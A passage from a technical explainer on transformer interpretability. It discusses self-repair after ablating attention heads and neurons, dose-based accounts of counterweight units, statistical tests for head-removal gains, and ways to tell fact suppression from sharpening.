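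The vectors still make the stream larger. If the rest of the stream has size 8 and a neuron adds a vector of size 6 at right angles to it, the total size is $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$. The normalisation then divides by 10 instead of 8, so every logit shrinks by a fifth. The order of the tokens stays almost the same, but the probabilities are spread more evenly across them. Removing the neuron would produce the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 in the earlier example.

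To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

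Attention heads could use the same route, either by writing in the nearly ignored directions themselves or by activating entropy neurons downstream. Stolfo and colleagues found an example of the second in repeated text, where induction heads activate entropy neurons that lower the model's confidence in the next repeated token. Removing such a head could raise the logit difference on well-known facts without affecting how the model recalls them. Direct logit attribution would miss this because it holds the divisor fixed.

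Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in training text. They move the prediction towards or away from common words, much like the last-layer push that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. These neurons do change the relative logits of tokens, so freezing the divisor would not remove their effect, but using a foil about as common as the right answer would hide most of it.

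### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) challenge Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is noisy and has several causes. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that later components already counteract the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal weakens this counteraction rather than switching on a repair.

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as the sport an athlete plays, so that one is true and the other false. The model has to answer "True" or "False", and the score is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly. The task draws on stored facts, but the model only has to judge a claim given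 in the prompt.

Researchers found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons in each model. Replacing the core's activation on one statement with its activation on the partner statement reduced the pair's combined score by 53% to 57%.

To compare different interventions, they place every replacement value on one scale. If the core's activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, let $m = (a+a')/2$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a'-a$ the contrast. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

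$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5, an average over other prompts | +0.5 | −0.5 |
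| 4, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0, zero ablation | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing the neuron pushes its activation past the value for "false" on the true statement and doubles the existing signal on the false one. A researcher who zeroed this neuron would believe that they had removed its information, but its activation would indicate "false" more strongly in both cases.

The dose also grows when the two activations are close together. If they are 6 and 5, zero ablation gives a dose of −11 on the first prompt. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs. Resampling from other true and false statements usually gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the donor, so it either leaves the signal almost unchanged or reverses it.

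They then measured how later units respond to the dose. These units are single neurons, or single directions in which an MLP or attention head can write. A unit's contribution is the amount by which the score falls when it receives its value from the partner prompt, with the core held at the matching dose on both prompts. Within the range from −1 to +1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

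$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its support for the verdict falls as the core's signal grows. If $\gamma$ is positive, the unit is a relay and passes the signal on.

The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model has an own value of −1.79 and a $\gamma$ of −1.16:

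- In the intact model (λ = 1), it contributes −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95.
- With the core's signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes −1.79.
- With the signal reversed (λ = −1), it contributes −1.79 + 1.16 = −0.63.

The neuron therefore opposes the verdict by 1.16 less when the core becomes inactive, which a removal experiment would record as self-repair. It never supports the verdict within this range.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most were MLP neurons, and 18 were parts of attention heads. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

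Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly straight. As they acknowledge, curves and simple interpolation between neighbouring doses predicted the same points better. The response levels off beyond −1, so the line is unreliable for the large doses that zero ablation sometimes produces.

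They also tested whole attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They swapped the outputs of the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and examined ten later heads from the known circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest in magnitude. The others were five backup heads and L10H0, which also carries country names in the capitals task.

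The second negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response, which became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues fixed L10H7 along with the core. They conclude that L11H10 receives the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, whose own response is strongly curved even though it passed their test for the law.

### One cause or several

Ahmad and colleagues' account can explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. With a random donor, the dose varies between draws, so a unit with a fixed slope responds differently each time. The account also fits McGrath and colleagues' late MLPs, which suppressed the leading token before the removal and suppressed it less afterwards. Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons that behaved this way. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the response changes gradually with the size of the signal and that the models' weights help predict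 how strong the response will be.

It is less convincing as the only explanation of self-repair. The experiments cover one verdict task at one token position, plus the GPT-2 test, and ordinary text often has no matching prompt from which to calculate a dose. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results do not rule out a unit that is unconnected to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after a removal.

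The two studies differ most on normalisation, but their figures don't contradict each other. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to it, and Rushing and Nanda attribute 30%. The 4.5% is the largest value for three selected units, one in each of three models, when Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal for another vector of similar or larger size. Such a swap needn't shrink the stream. They say that deletion does tend to shrink it and still needs a control with frozen normalisation.

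For the heads studied here, it seems safest to treat standing opposition and rescaling as separate causes that can occur together. If a removal raises the answer's score, the researcher needs to measure both.

### Backups that appear only after a removal

A backup head may have almost no effect until the main heads are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026). Removing the three main name movers changed the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

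A sweep of the intact model can miss such heads completely. Their method therefore measures each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and looks for growth. In a simplified example, the effects might be:

| Head | Effect with the main heads present | Effect with the main heads removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Independently useful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
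| Irrelevant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The backup head and the irrelevant head look the same in the first column, and the second column doesn't show whether a head became important or always was. Gong and colleagues actually measure how much the whole set of logits changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so they don't need to specify a right answer or a foil.

Their ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. To test whether any similar damage would reveal the same heads, they removed other sets of three heads that had matching effects on the output, and the ranking's success rate fell to about 40%.

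They also removed the main heads while holding the selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which shows that the backups' change in output had been limiting the drop. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it tests the backups' response directly.

The measure has no sign, so an increase could mean that a head now helps the answer more or harms it more. To study suppression, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison using the logit difference. The task also supplies the right name in the prompt, so backups for factual recall may be organised differently.

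A head can look like a dormant backup and still follow the dose law. Suppose its own value is +0.2 and its slope is −0.2. The two parts cancel in the intact model, so the head contributes nothing, but it contributes 0.2 when the main signal disappears. In a removal experiment, the head would appear to switch on, while a series of doses would show its contribution rising steadily. The five backup heads that fitted Ahmad and colleagues' law could be behaving this way.

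Not every removal reveals a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and then searching for replacements. The same search method found no strong, compact backup in any of the models. Many weakly contributing components could still compensate without forming a circuit that the method would detect.

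### Separating the direct effect from the response

The researcher can separate the parts of a removal's effect by repeating the removal with different components held at their intact values. Suppose the intact logit difference is 2.00, the head contributes 0.50, and removing it reduces the normalisation divisor from 10.4 to 10.

| Run | Logit difference | Part of the effect added at this step |
|---|---|---|
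| Intact model | 2.00 | |
| Head replaced, with later outputs and the divisor frozen | 1.50 | Direct effect: +0.50 |
| Head replaced, with only later outputs frozen | 1.56 | Normalisation: −0.06 |
| Head replaced, with nothing frozen | 2.10 | Later heads and MLPs: −0.54 |

The parts add up to a total effect of −0.10, so the head appears to suppress the answer in an ordinary removal experiment even though it adds 0.50 to the answer's lead. Almost all of the reversal comes from later heads and MLPs.

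The second row should agree with direct logit attribution after subtracting the replacement's own contribution. If it doesn't, something that should be frozen is probably still changing. When the researcher removes the head at every position, later components need to be frozen at every position too, because later heads can carry changes from earlier tokens to the last one.

The split between the last two steps depends on their order. When later components respond, they change the size of the stream again, and the last row includes that further rescaling. An additional run with later components free but the divisor frozen shows how much the order matters. If the two splits differ greatly, reporting both is better than giving normalisation a single percentage.

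To find which components responded, the researcher can compare every later head's and MLP's direct contribution before and after the removal, using the same divisor for both. The component with the largest change is a candidate, and the researcher can test it by repeating the removal while holding that component at its intact output. If an MLP caused the rise from 1.56 to 2.10, freezing it should remove most of the rise. Path patching can then show whether the MLP responded to the head directly or through another component.

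When a removal has little effect, the next step is to remove the head together with its suspected backups. If the combined damage is much greater than the sum of the separate effects, the components can probably substitute for one another. When matched prompts are available, a series of partial replacements can show whether the response is steady or begins only after most of the signal is gone.

These measurements should be made on each prompt before averaging, because an average induced effect near zero could mean either that later components never respond or that they restore the answer on half the prompts and damage it further on the rest.

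## Checking that an improvement is real and what it costs

Some head will rank first in every sweep, even in a model where no head suppresses factual recall. With hundreds of heads and a small prompt set, the improvement from removing that head can look large by chance.

### How large a gain chance can produce

Suppose a researcher removes each of the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B in turn and tests recall on 200 prompts. Each removal flips exactly 10 answers, and each flip is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong, independently of the others. No head therefore has any real effect on recall.

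If *k* of the 10 flips help, the net gain is *k* − (10 − *k*) = 2*k* − 10 answers. To gain at least 8 answers, or 4 percentage points, at least 9 of the flips must help. For a single head, the probability is

$$P(k \ge 9) = \frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

The probability that at least one of the 384 heads does this well is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{11}{1024}\right)^{384} \approx 0.98$$

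On average, about four heads would show a net gain of at least 8 correct answers when removed, and another four would show a net loss of at least 8. A researcher could therefore report four suppressing heads and four aiding heads when none exist. For each head, the probability that all 10 changed answers are gains is 1/1024, so the probability that this happens for at least one of the 384 heads is 1 − (1023/1024)<sup>384</sup>, or about 0.31.

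In a real model, the effects of removing different heads are not independent, because many different removals will flip the model's answers to prompts on which it is nearly undecided. This changes the exact probabilities, but the problem remains. Searching for groups of heads makes it worse, since 384 heads form over nine million groups of three.

One solution is to require stronger evidence for each head. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% means using a threshold of 0.05/384, or 0.00013, for each head. A head that flips only ten answers can't pass, because even ten helpful flips out of ten have a 0.00098 probability of occurring by chance. The smallest result that passes is 13 helpful flips out of 13. Testing the chosen head on new prompts is usually easier. If the head has no real effect and again flips 10 answers, the chance of a net gain of 8 or more is only 1.1%.

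### Rules for a fair test

The researcher should use one set of prompts to choose the heads, the number of heads, the replacement value and the measure, and should settle these choices before looking at the prompts in the test set. The two sets should contain different facts, not just different wordings of the same ones.

Removing random groups of heads, of the same size and from the same layers, helps show whether a gain is specific to the chosen heads. Held-out prompts guard against gains that are due to luck in the original prompts, but not against a gain that almost any removal would produce, for example by making the model less likely to answer "the". With only five random groups, the chosen group can beat all of them by luck one time in six, so it is preferable to use at least 19, which reduces that chance to one in twenty or less.

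**Report paired uncertainty.** The intact and ablated models answer the same prompts, so only the flipped answers carry information about the difference. If *b* answers become right and *c* become wrong out of *n*, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 9 helpful flips and 1 harmful one on 200 prompts, the gain is 4 points with a standard error of about 1.6. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of about 5 points at an accuracy near 50%, which is too large to detect the gain. When there are only a few flips, an exact calculation like the one above is more reliable than this formula.

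Khan, P and Shaik (2026) followed most of these rules in *Deneb-Vritra*, a study of a different problem. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and scores a list of answer options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. They looked for heads responsible for this shortcut, so a lower rate of following the name is an improvement here.

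They ranked all 448 heads on 80 questions about company departments and text topics. They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages and tested the model on 160 questions about hardware failures and sentiment. For comparison, they removed five random groups of heads of each size. They also measured normal accuracy, with every name attached to its own description.

| Heads removed | Shortcut rate, chosen heads | Shortcut rate, random heads | Normal accuracy, chosen heads | Normal accuracy, random heads |
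|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

The result for ten heads is weak evidence because its 95% interval (59.3% to 73.7%) just includes the random average. Removing 80 heads has a much larger effect, but it also cuts normal accuracy by more than half. The failure questions have five options and the sentiment questions have three, so a model that guessed at random would follow the name about 27% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement at 80 heads could therefore come from damage that pushes the model towards random guessing.

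Khan and colleagues matched the random groups for size but don't mention matching them by layer, although 15 of the 20 leading heads were in layers 11 to 17. A narrower intervention, blocking each option's marker from attending to the option's own name in layers 14 to 17, worked better and cut the shortcut rate to 19.4%. Normal accuracy changed by −0.3 points, with a paired interval from −2.2 to +1.6. The separate intervals for the two accuracies are each more than six points wide, so they would have given a much less precise estimate of this change.

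### Can removing heads improve a model on purpose?

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, asked whether a model has a small set of heads whose removal improves its performance on a given task without further training. They call this question Capability Enhancement Localization. They tested three instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, each with 576 or 672 heads. They zeroed at most three heads at a time, at every token position.

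For each model and task, they searched in two stages:

1. They zeroed every head separately on a discovery set and kept the ten whose removal helped most. If two heads gave the same gain, they preferred the one that broke fewer right answers.
2. They tried all 165 pairs and triples of those ten heads on the same questions, then chose the best single head, pair or triple.

They then fixed that choice and measured its effect on a separate test set. The table shows accuracy before and after removal, in percent.

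| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.40 → 83.50 | 89.50 → 90.90 | 68.00 → 74.30 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,270 | 82.57 → 84.92 | 80.21 → 82.35 | 78.72 → 81.25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 10,042 | 75.75 → 77.05 | 75.02 → 76.66 | 71.64 → 73.78 |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 500 | 50.40 → 52.00 | 60.40 → 62.20 | 47.80 → 53.00 |

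SmolLM3 gained 13.1 points on arithmetic, which removed 44% of its errors. Llama gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on programming, but the other nine gains were below 2.6 points.

The test questions played no part in the search, so selection by chance can't explain the overall pattern. If the removals had no effect and the 12 results were independent, all 12 would be positive only about once in 4,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, but the sizes of the test sets allow a rough check. Eight of the gains are more than twice their standard error, even if we treat the intact and ablated runs as separate samples, which overstates the uncertainty. The exceptions are Qwen's gain on arithmetic and all three gains on programming.

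SmolLM3's gain on programming is only 8 problems out of 500, and the published accuracies don't show how many answers changed. If 40 changed, 24 for the better and 16 for the worse, chance would produce a gain at least that large about 13% of the time. If only 8 changed, all for the better, the same gain would be convincing.

Nguyen and colleagues also report no comparison with removing random heads and no test of the ablated models on other tasks, both of which are important controls. They acknowledge that they might have found different heads with a different discovery sample. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the large arithmetic gain reflects better calculation or just a better fit to the expected form of the answer.

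None of the tasks tests factual recall when the answer isn't in the prompt. BoolQ comes closest, but it supplies a passage that contains the evidence. The results therefore show that removing a few heads can improve held-out performance, but not whether it can improve recall of facts stored in the model.

### What random heads do to the same tasks

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which shares two authors with the previous study, gives some idea of what the missing random control might have shown. Its main aim is the opposite one, to find heads whose removal damages a skill. Instead of testing heads one at a time, the experimenters remove many random subsets and record the accuracy each time. They then fit

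$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where *y* lists the accuracies, *β*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, *Φ* records which heads were absent in each run, *x* holds the estimated effect of removing each head, and *ε* is the error. The fit includes a penalty that sets most of the effects to zero. This can work with 100 runs in a model of 1,024 heads if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. Interactions between heads, such as backups, go into the error term.

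This method chose the five heads mentioned earlier, whose removal cost Llama-3.1-8B about 41 points on grade-school mathematics. Removing five random heads lowered the same score by only 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The random test also covered all four tasks in the table above. (Negative numbers are losses here, as in the study's other results.)

| Task | Average change with five random heads removed | Standard deviation |
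|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +0.93 points | 3.90 |
| BoolQ | −0.53 | 0.13 |
| HellaSwag | −0.78 | 0.53 |
| MBPP | −1.15 | 2.28 |

By this standard, Llama-3.2-3B's gain of 6.3 points on arithmetic is only 1.4 standard deviations above the random average, while SmolLM3's gain of 13.1 points is 3.1 standard deviations above it. The gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are small but much larger than we would expect from random removal. This comparison is rough because the spread comes from a larger model with more heads removed, and probably from only a few random draws. Still, it shows that arithmetic scores can move by several points when the removed heads have no special connection to arithmetic.

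The same experiments show why random heads should come from the same layers as the heads being tested. A few "universal" heads in the first two layers affect almost everything. Removing L1H29 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average mathematics score by 81 points and its programming score by 63. The model kept answering programming problems with a function that tests for prime numbers, whatever the question. A harmless late head will look unusually good if it is compared with random groups that include heads like this one.

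The choice of heads is less stable than the effect of removing them. With 100 runs, the method recovered on average one of the two heads that ranked highest when each was removed separately, and a third of the top five. But removing heads chosen on grade-school problems also lowered scores on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60.2 points. A researcher studying recall could test for similar transfer, for example by choosing heads on one set of capital-city questions and removing them on another set written independently.

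### A few heads help, and many cause collapse

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed increasing numbers of heads until the model failed. They tested StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on ten kinds of gap in Java programs.

They grouped each head's attention patterns by appearance, then trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. To find the heads that mattered most to the classifier, they used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Some of these heads had patterns associated with correct answers, and others had patterns associated with errors.

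Zeroing a few heads of either kind improved the model's net score. The largest gain was 271 answers out of 2,000, when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the end of a line. Predicting string literals (quoted text that the model often has to infer) is the closer of the two tasks to factual recall, and the largest gain there was 112, in the smallest model.

Removing more heads made performance collapse. On string literals, the smallest model got every answer wrong after removal of about 200 heads associated with correct answers, or 100 associated with errors, out of 720. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the classifier had found heads that mattered to the model's performance.

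Removing a few heads helped whether they were associated with errors or with correct answers, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the removed heads made the model worse. If the heads associated with errors were simply harmful, removing the ones associated with correct answers should have hurt. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, and that removing some heads settles the competition while removing too many destroys the last working circuit. They haven't tested this explanation.

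The headline gain of 13.6% also depends on how they chose the test prompts. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts the model had originally answered correctly and 1,000 it had answered incorrectly, a form of the filtering problem described earlier. If the model's usual accuracy is *p*, and removal corrects a share *g* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *l* of its right ones, the real gain in accuracy is

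$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

Suppose the usual accuracy is 80%. A net gain of 271 could hide very different results:

| Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain on the balanced set | Change in usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 29 of 1,000 | 13.6 points | +3.7 points |
| 421 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 13.6 points | −3.6 points |

The second removal would make the model worse in ordinary use. The reported gain is also the largest across several models and numbers of removed heads, so a new test with the number of heads fixed in advance would probably give a smaller gain.

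### Why successful training could leave a head worth removing

If removing a head improves a task, that does not necessarily mean training failed to correct a fault. Nguyen and colleagues prove this by analysing a small attention model with three heads that learns two tasks at the same time.

Each task uses random inputs that are either +1 or −1:

- Task A supplies *U* and *V*. The right answer is *bV*, so the model should ignore *U*.
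- Task B supplies *U* and *W*. The right answer is *aU* + *cW*, so the model should use *U*.

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and each weight is the sum of contributions from the three heads. It has to use the same weight on *U* in both tasks. If the three weights are *w*<sub>0</sub>, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, the average squared errors are

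$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1-b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2 + (w_2-c)^2$$

Task A needs *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and task B needs *w*<sub>0</sub> = *a*. Training reaches the best compromise for the two tasks together, which is *w*<sub>0</sub> = *a*/2, *w*<sub>1</sub> = *b* and *w*<sub>2</sub> = *c*.

The errors depend only on each total weight, so the three heads could split each weight in any proportion. The first theorem shows that training from very small random values gives almost all of each weight to one head. For each input, a head has four trainable numbers, and its contribution is roughly their product while they are small. Each number grows in proportion to the product of the other three. If one head's numbers are all 0.02 and another's are all 0.01, the first head's numbers grow eight times as fast. The leading head soon supplies the whole weight, which removes the error, so the other heads stop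 growing.

Each head is equally likely to win each input, and the three contests are independent. The head that wins *U* therefore differs from the heads that win *V* and *W* with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. The second theorem concerns this case. With *a* = 2, removing the head for *U* has the following effect:

| Model | Weight on *U* | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
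| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head for *U* removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Task A becomes perfect, while the error on task B quadruples. The head was the model's compromise between two tasks, and a researcher who tested only task A would mistake it for a defect. (Task A would also improve if the same head carried *U* and *W*, because task A never uses *W*. In that case task B would lose even more.)

The simplified model leaves out most of a transformer. It has one layer, no MLPs and no final normalisation, so nothing can respond when a head is removed. The features are supplied in advance, and restrictions on the weight matrices prevent the features from interacting. Training uses unlimited noiseless data and starts from very small values.

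The most important restriction is that the model can't change its use of *U* according to the task. The inputs reveal the task, since *W* is absent from task A and *V* from task B. A more flexible model could therefore ignore *U* in one task and use it in the other, without any compromise. Real attention heads can adjust to the prompt like this, at least to some extent. The theorems therefore prove that removal can be beneficial even after successful training, but not that this conflict caused the gains in the three language models. To test that explanation, the experimenters would need to find a second task on which the model does worse when they remove the chosen heads.

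### Are the chosen heads specific to the task?

Random heads are a fairly weak control, because removing heads that matter to every task will also have a larger effect than removing random ones. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a stricter control. They compared the damage to a task from removing the components chosen for it with the damage from removing components chosen for other tasks.

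They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the task with Mary and John, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they used gradient-based methods to estimate which 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out questions.

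For most tasks, this did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But removing another task's circuit was often just as harmful. If $\Delta_{A,B}$ is the loss on task *A* when they remove the circuit for task *B*, their measure is

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_{A,A} - \text{average of } \Delta_{A,B} \text{ over the other tasks}$$

The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. With circuits of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

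These results seem to conflict with those for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, whose removal lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point, but the two experiments removed very different components. The mathematics group had five heads and excluded universal heads, while the circuits were much larger and included whole MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The lack of specificity is therefore a stronger warning about large circuits than about small groups of heads.

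Comparing two relations can help test whether an improvement in recall is specific to one of them. A researcher who finds heads whose removal improves answers about capitals could run the same search for official languages, then test the effect of removing each group of heads on both relations. If removing either group improves answers about capitals by the same amount, the evidence doesn't support a mechanism specific to capitals.

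### The costs to measure

A small fall in the average of several benchmarks can hide a severe loss on one task. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, for example, removing a single head reduced two multiple-choice tests of knowledge to the 25% expected from guessing, while the average of three other benchmarks hardly changed. The researcher therefore needs to choose tests that the removed head could plausibly affect. For factual recall, at least four matter:

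- **Other relations.** Recall of sports, languages, companies and dates should each have its own result. If removal improves sports by 10 points and lowers nine other relations by 1 point each, the average rises by 0.1 even though nine of the ten relations got worse.
- **Conflict prompts.** These should include both false and true statements, because a head that suppresses copying has opposite effects on the two.
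- **Loss on ordinary text.** This measures how well the model predicts text unrelated to the recall test. The difference may be small, as it was for L10H7, so the test needs a lot of text. If the change varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring its average to within 0.002 (one standard error) takes 10,000 independent tokens. Tokens from the same document are related, so the researcher should resample whole documents.
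- **Calibration.** A removal may leave the answers unchanged but make the model too confident or not confident enough. This is a particular concern for a head such as L10H7, which seems to reduce overconfidence.

A common measure of calibration sorts predictions into groups by the model's confidence. If group *g* contains *n<sub>g</sub>* of the *N* predictions, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{average confidence}_g\big|$$

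Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of prompts and gives its answers an average probability of 0.70. Removing a head leaves accuracy at 70% but raises the average probability to 0.80, so the group's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.10. The probability of the right answer may have increased on most of these prompts, so a researcher looking only at those probabilities could report better recall.

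To check for this, the researcher can divide all the logits by a single number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They choose the best temperature for the intact and ablated models separately, using the discovery prompts, and then compare the two models on the test prompts. If the gain in the right answer's log-probability disappears, removing the head mainly changed the model's confidence, and adjusting the temperature alone would have achieved the same gain.

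## Judging a claim that a head suppresses facts

If removing a head raises the recall score, the head may be suppressing facts, but there are at least six other explanations. Several can be true at once, so the researcher needs to know how much of the gain each explains.

### Seven explanations for the same gain

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The head lowers stored answers | The right answer's own logit rises across many relations, although the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and unrelated predictions barely change | Change the country that the head reads and see whether the capital it lowers changes too |
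| The head lowers any token that the model is about to repeat | Removal raises the score if the prompt states the right answer and lowers it if the prompt states the foil | State the right answer in one set of prompts and the foil in another |
| The head supports a rival answer | The rival's logit falls, while the right answer's hardly moves | Report the two logits separately, then change the foil |
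| Removal sharpens all outputs | Entropy falls on every kind of prompt, and all the gaps between logits grow by about the same factor, including those that favour wrong answers | Sharpen the intact model by the same amount and compare |
| Removal disturbs later layers | The gain depends on the replacement value, and predictions on ordinary text get worse | Repeat with mean and matched resample ablation, and measure the loss on ordinary text |
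| Later components overcompensate | The head's direct effect helps the answer, but its removal raises the score | Freeze later components at their intact outputs and remove the head again |
| The head came first by chance | The gain shrinks towards zero on new facts | Fix the choice of head, then compare it with random heads from the same layer on held-out facts |

Held-out facts are a sensible first check, because a gain that disappears there needs no further explanation. Reporting separate logits and entropy requires no extra runs. Testing a second replacement value requires another set of runs and matters most for heads with a large average output, where zero and mean ablation can give effects with opposite signs. Optimal ablation is one option for the second value, and Li and Janson report that it located the components used in factual recall better than earlier methods did.

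You can't rule out that a head suppresses stored answers by examining its weights alone. A late head may not lower the logit for "Paris" when its input is the bare token "France", but may do so once earlier MLPs have added facts about France to that position. Swapping the country in real prompts tests for this.

### Telling sharpening from suppression

Sharpening is easy to mistake for suppression because removing a head can raise the average logit difference by the same amount in either case. In the example below, removing one head multiplies every logit by 1.4, while removing the other undoes a 0.6 reduction in each right answer's logit.

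| Prompt | Intact logit difference | After sharpening | After losing the suppressing head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Sharpening and losing the suppressing head produce the same average but different results on individual prompts. On a plot of the new difference against the old one, sharpening gives a line through the origin with a slope of 1.4, while losing the suppressing head gives a line with a slope of 1, shifted up by 0.6. Prompt D is especially useful because sharpening strengthens the model's preference for the wrong answer there. Dropping the prompts that the model got wrong would have removed this evidence.

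Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in neurons that lower a model's confidence. These neurons made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong.

The intact model can also serve as a control. The researcher multiplies its logits by a constant *c*, chosen so that its average entropy matches that of the ablated model, and then calculates

$$\text{extra gain} = s_{\text{ablated}} - c\,s_{\text{intact}}$$

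where *s* is the average logit difference. In the example, *c* is 1.4 for the sharpened model and the extra gain is 2.1 − 1.4 × 1.5 = 0. An extra gain well above zero on held-out facts would mean that the removal had done something besides sharpening.

### A claim to test: suppressors in the first layer

*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025) is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. It argues that a few heads in a model's first layer explain why language models "trade factuality for hedging". The main experiment removes heads 0:2, 0:4 and 0:7 (layer 0, heads 2, 4 and 7) from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

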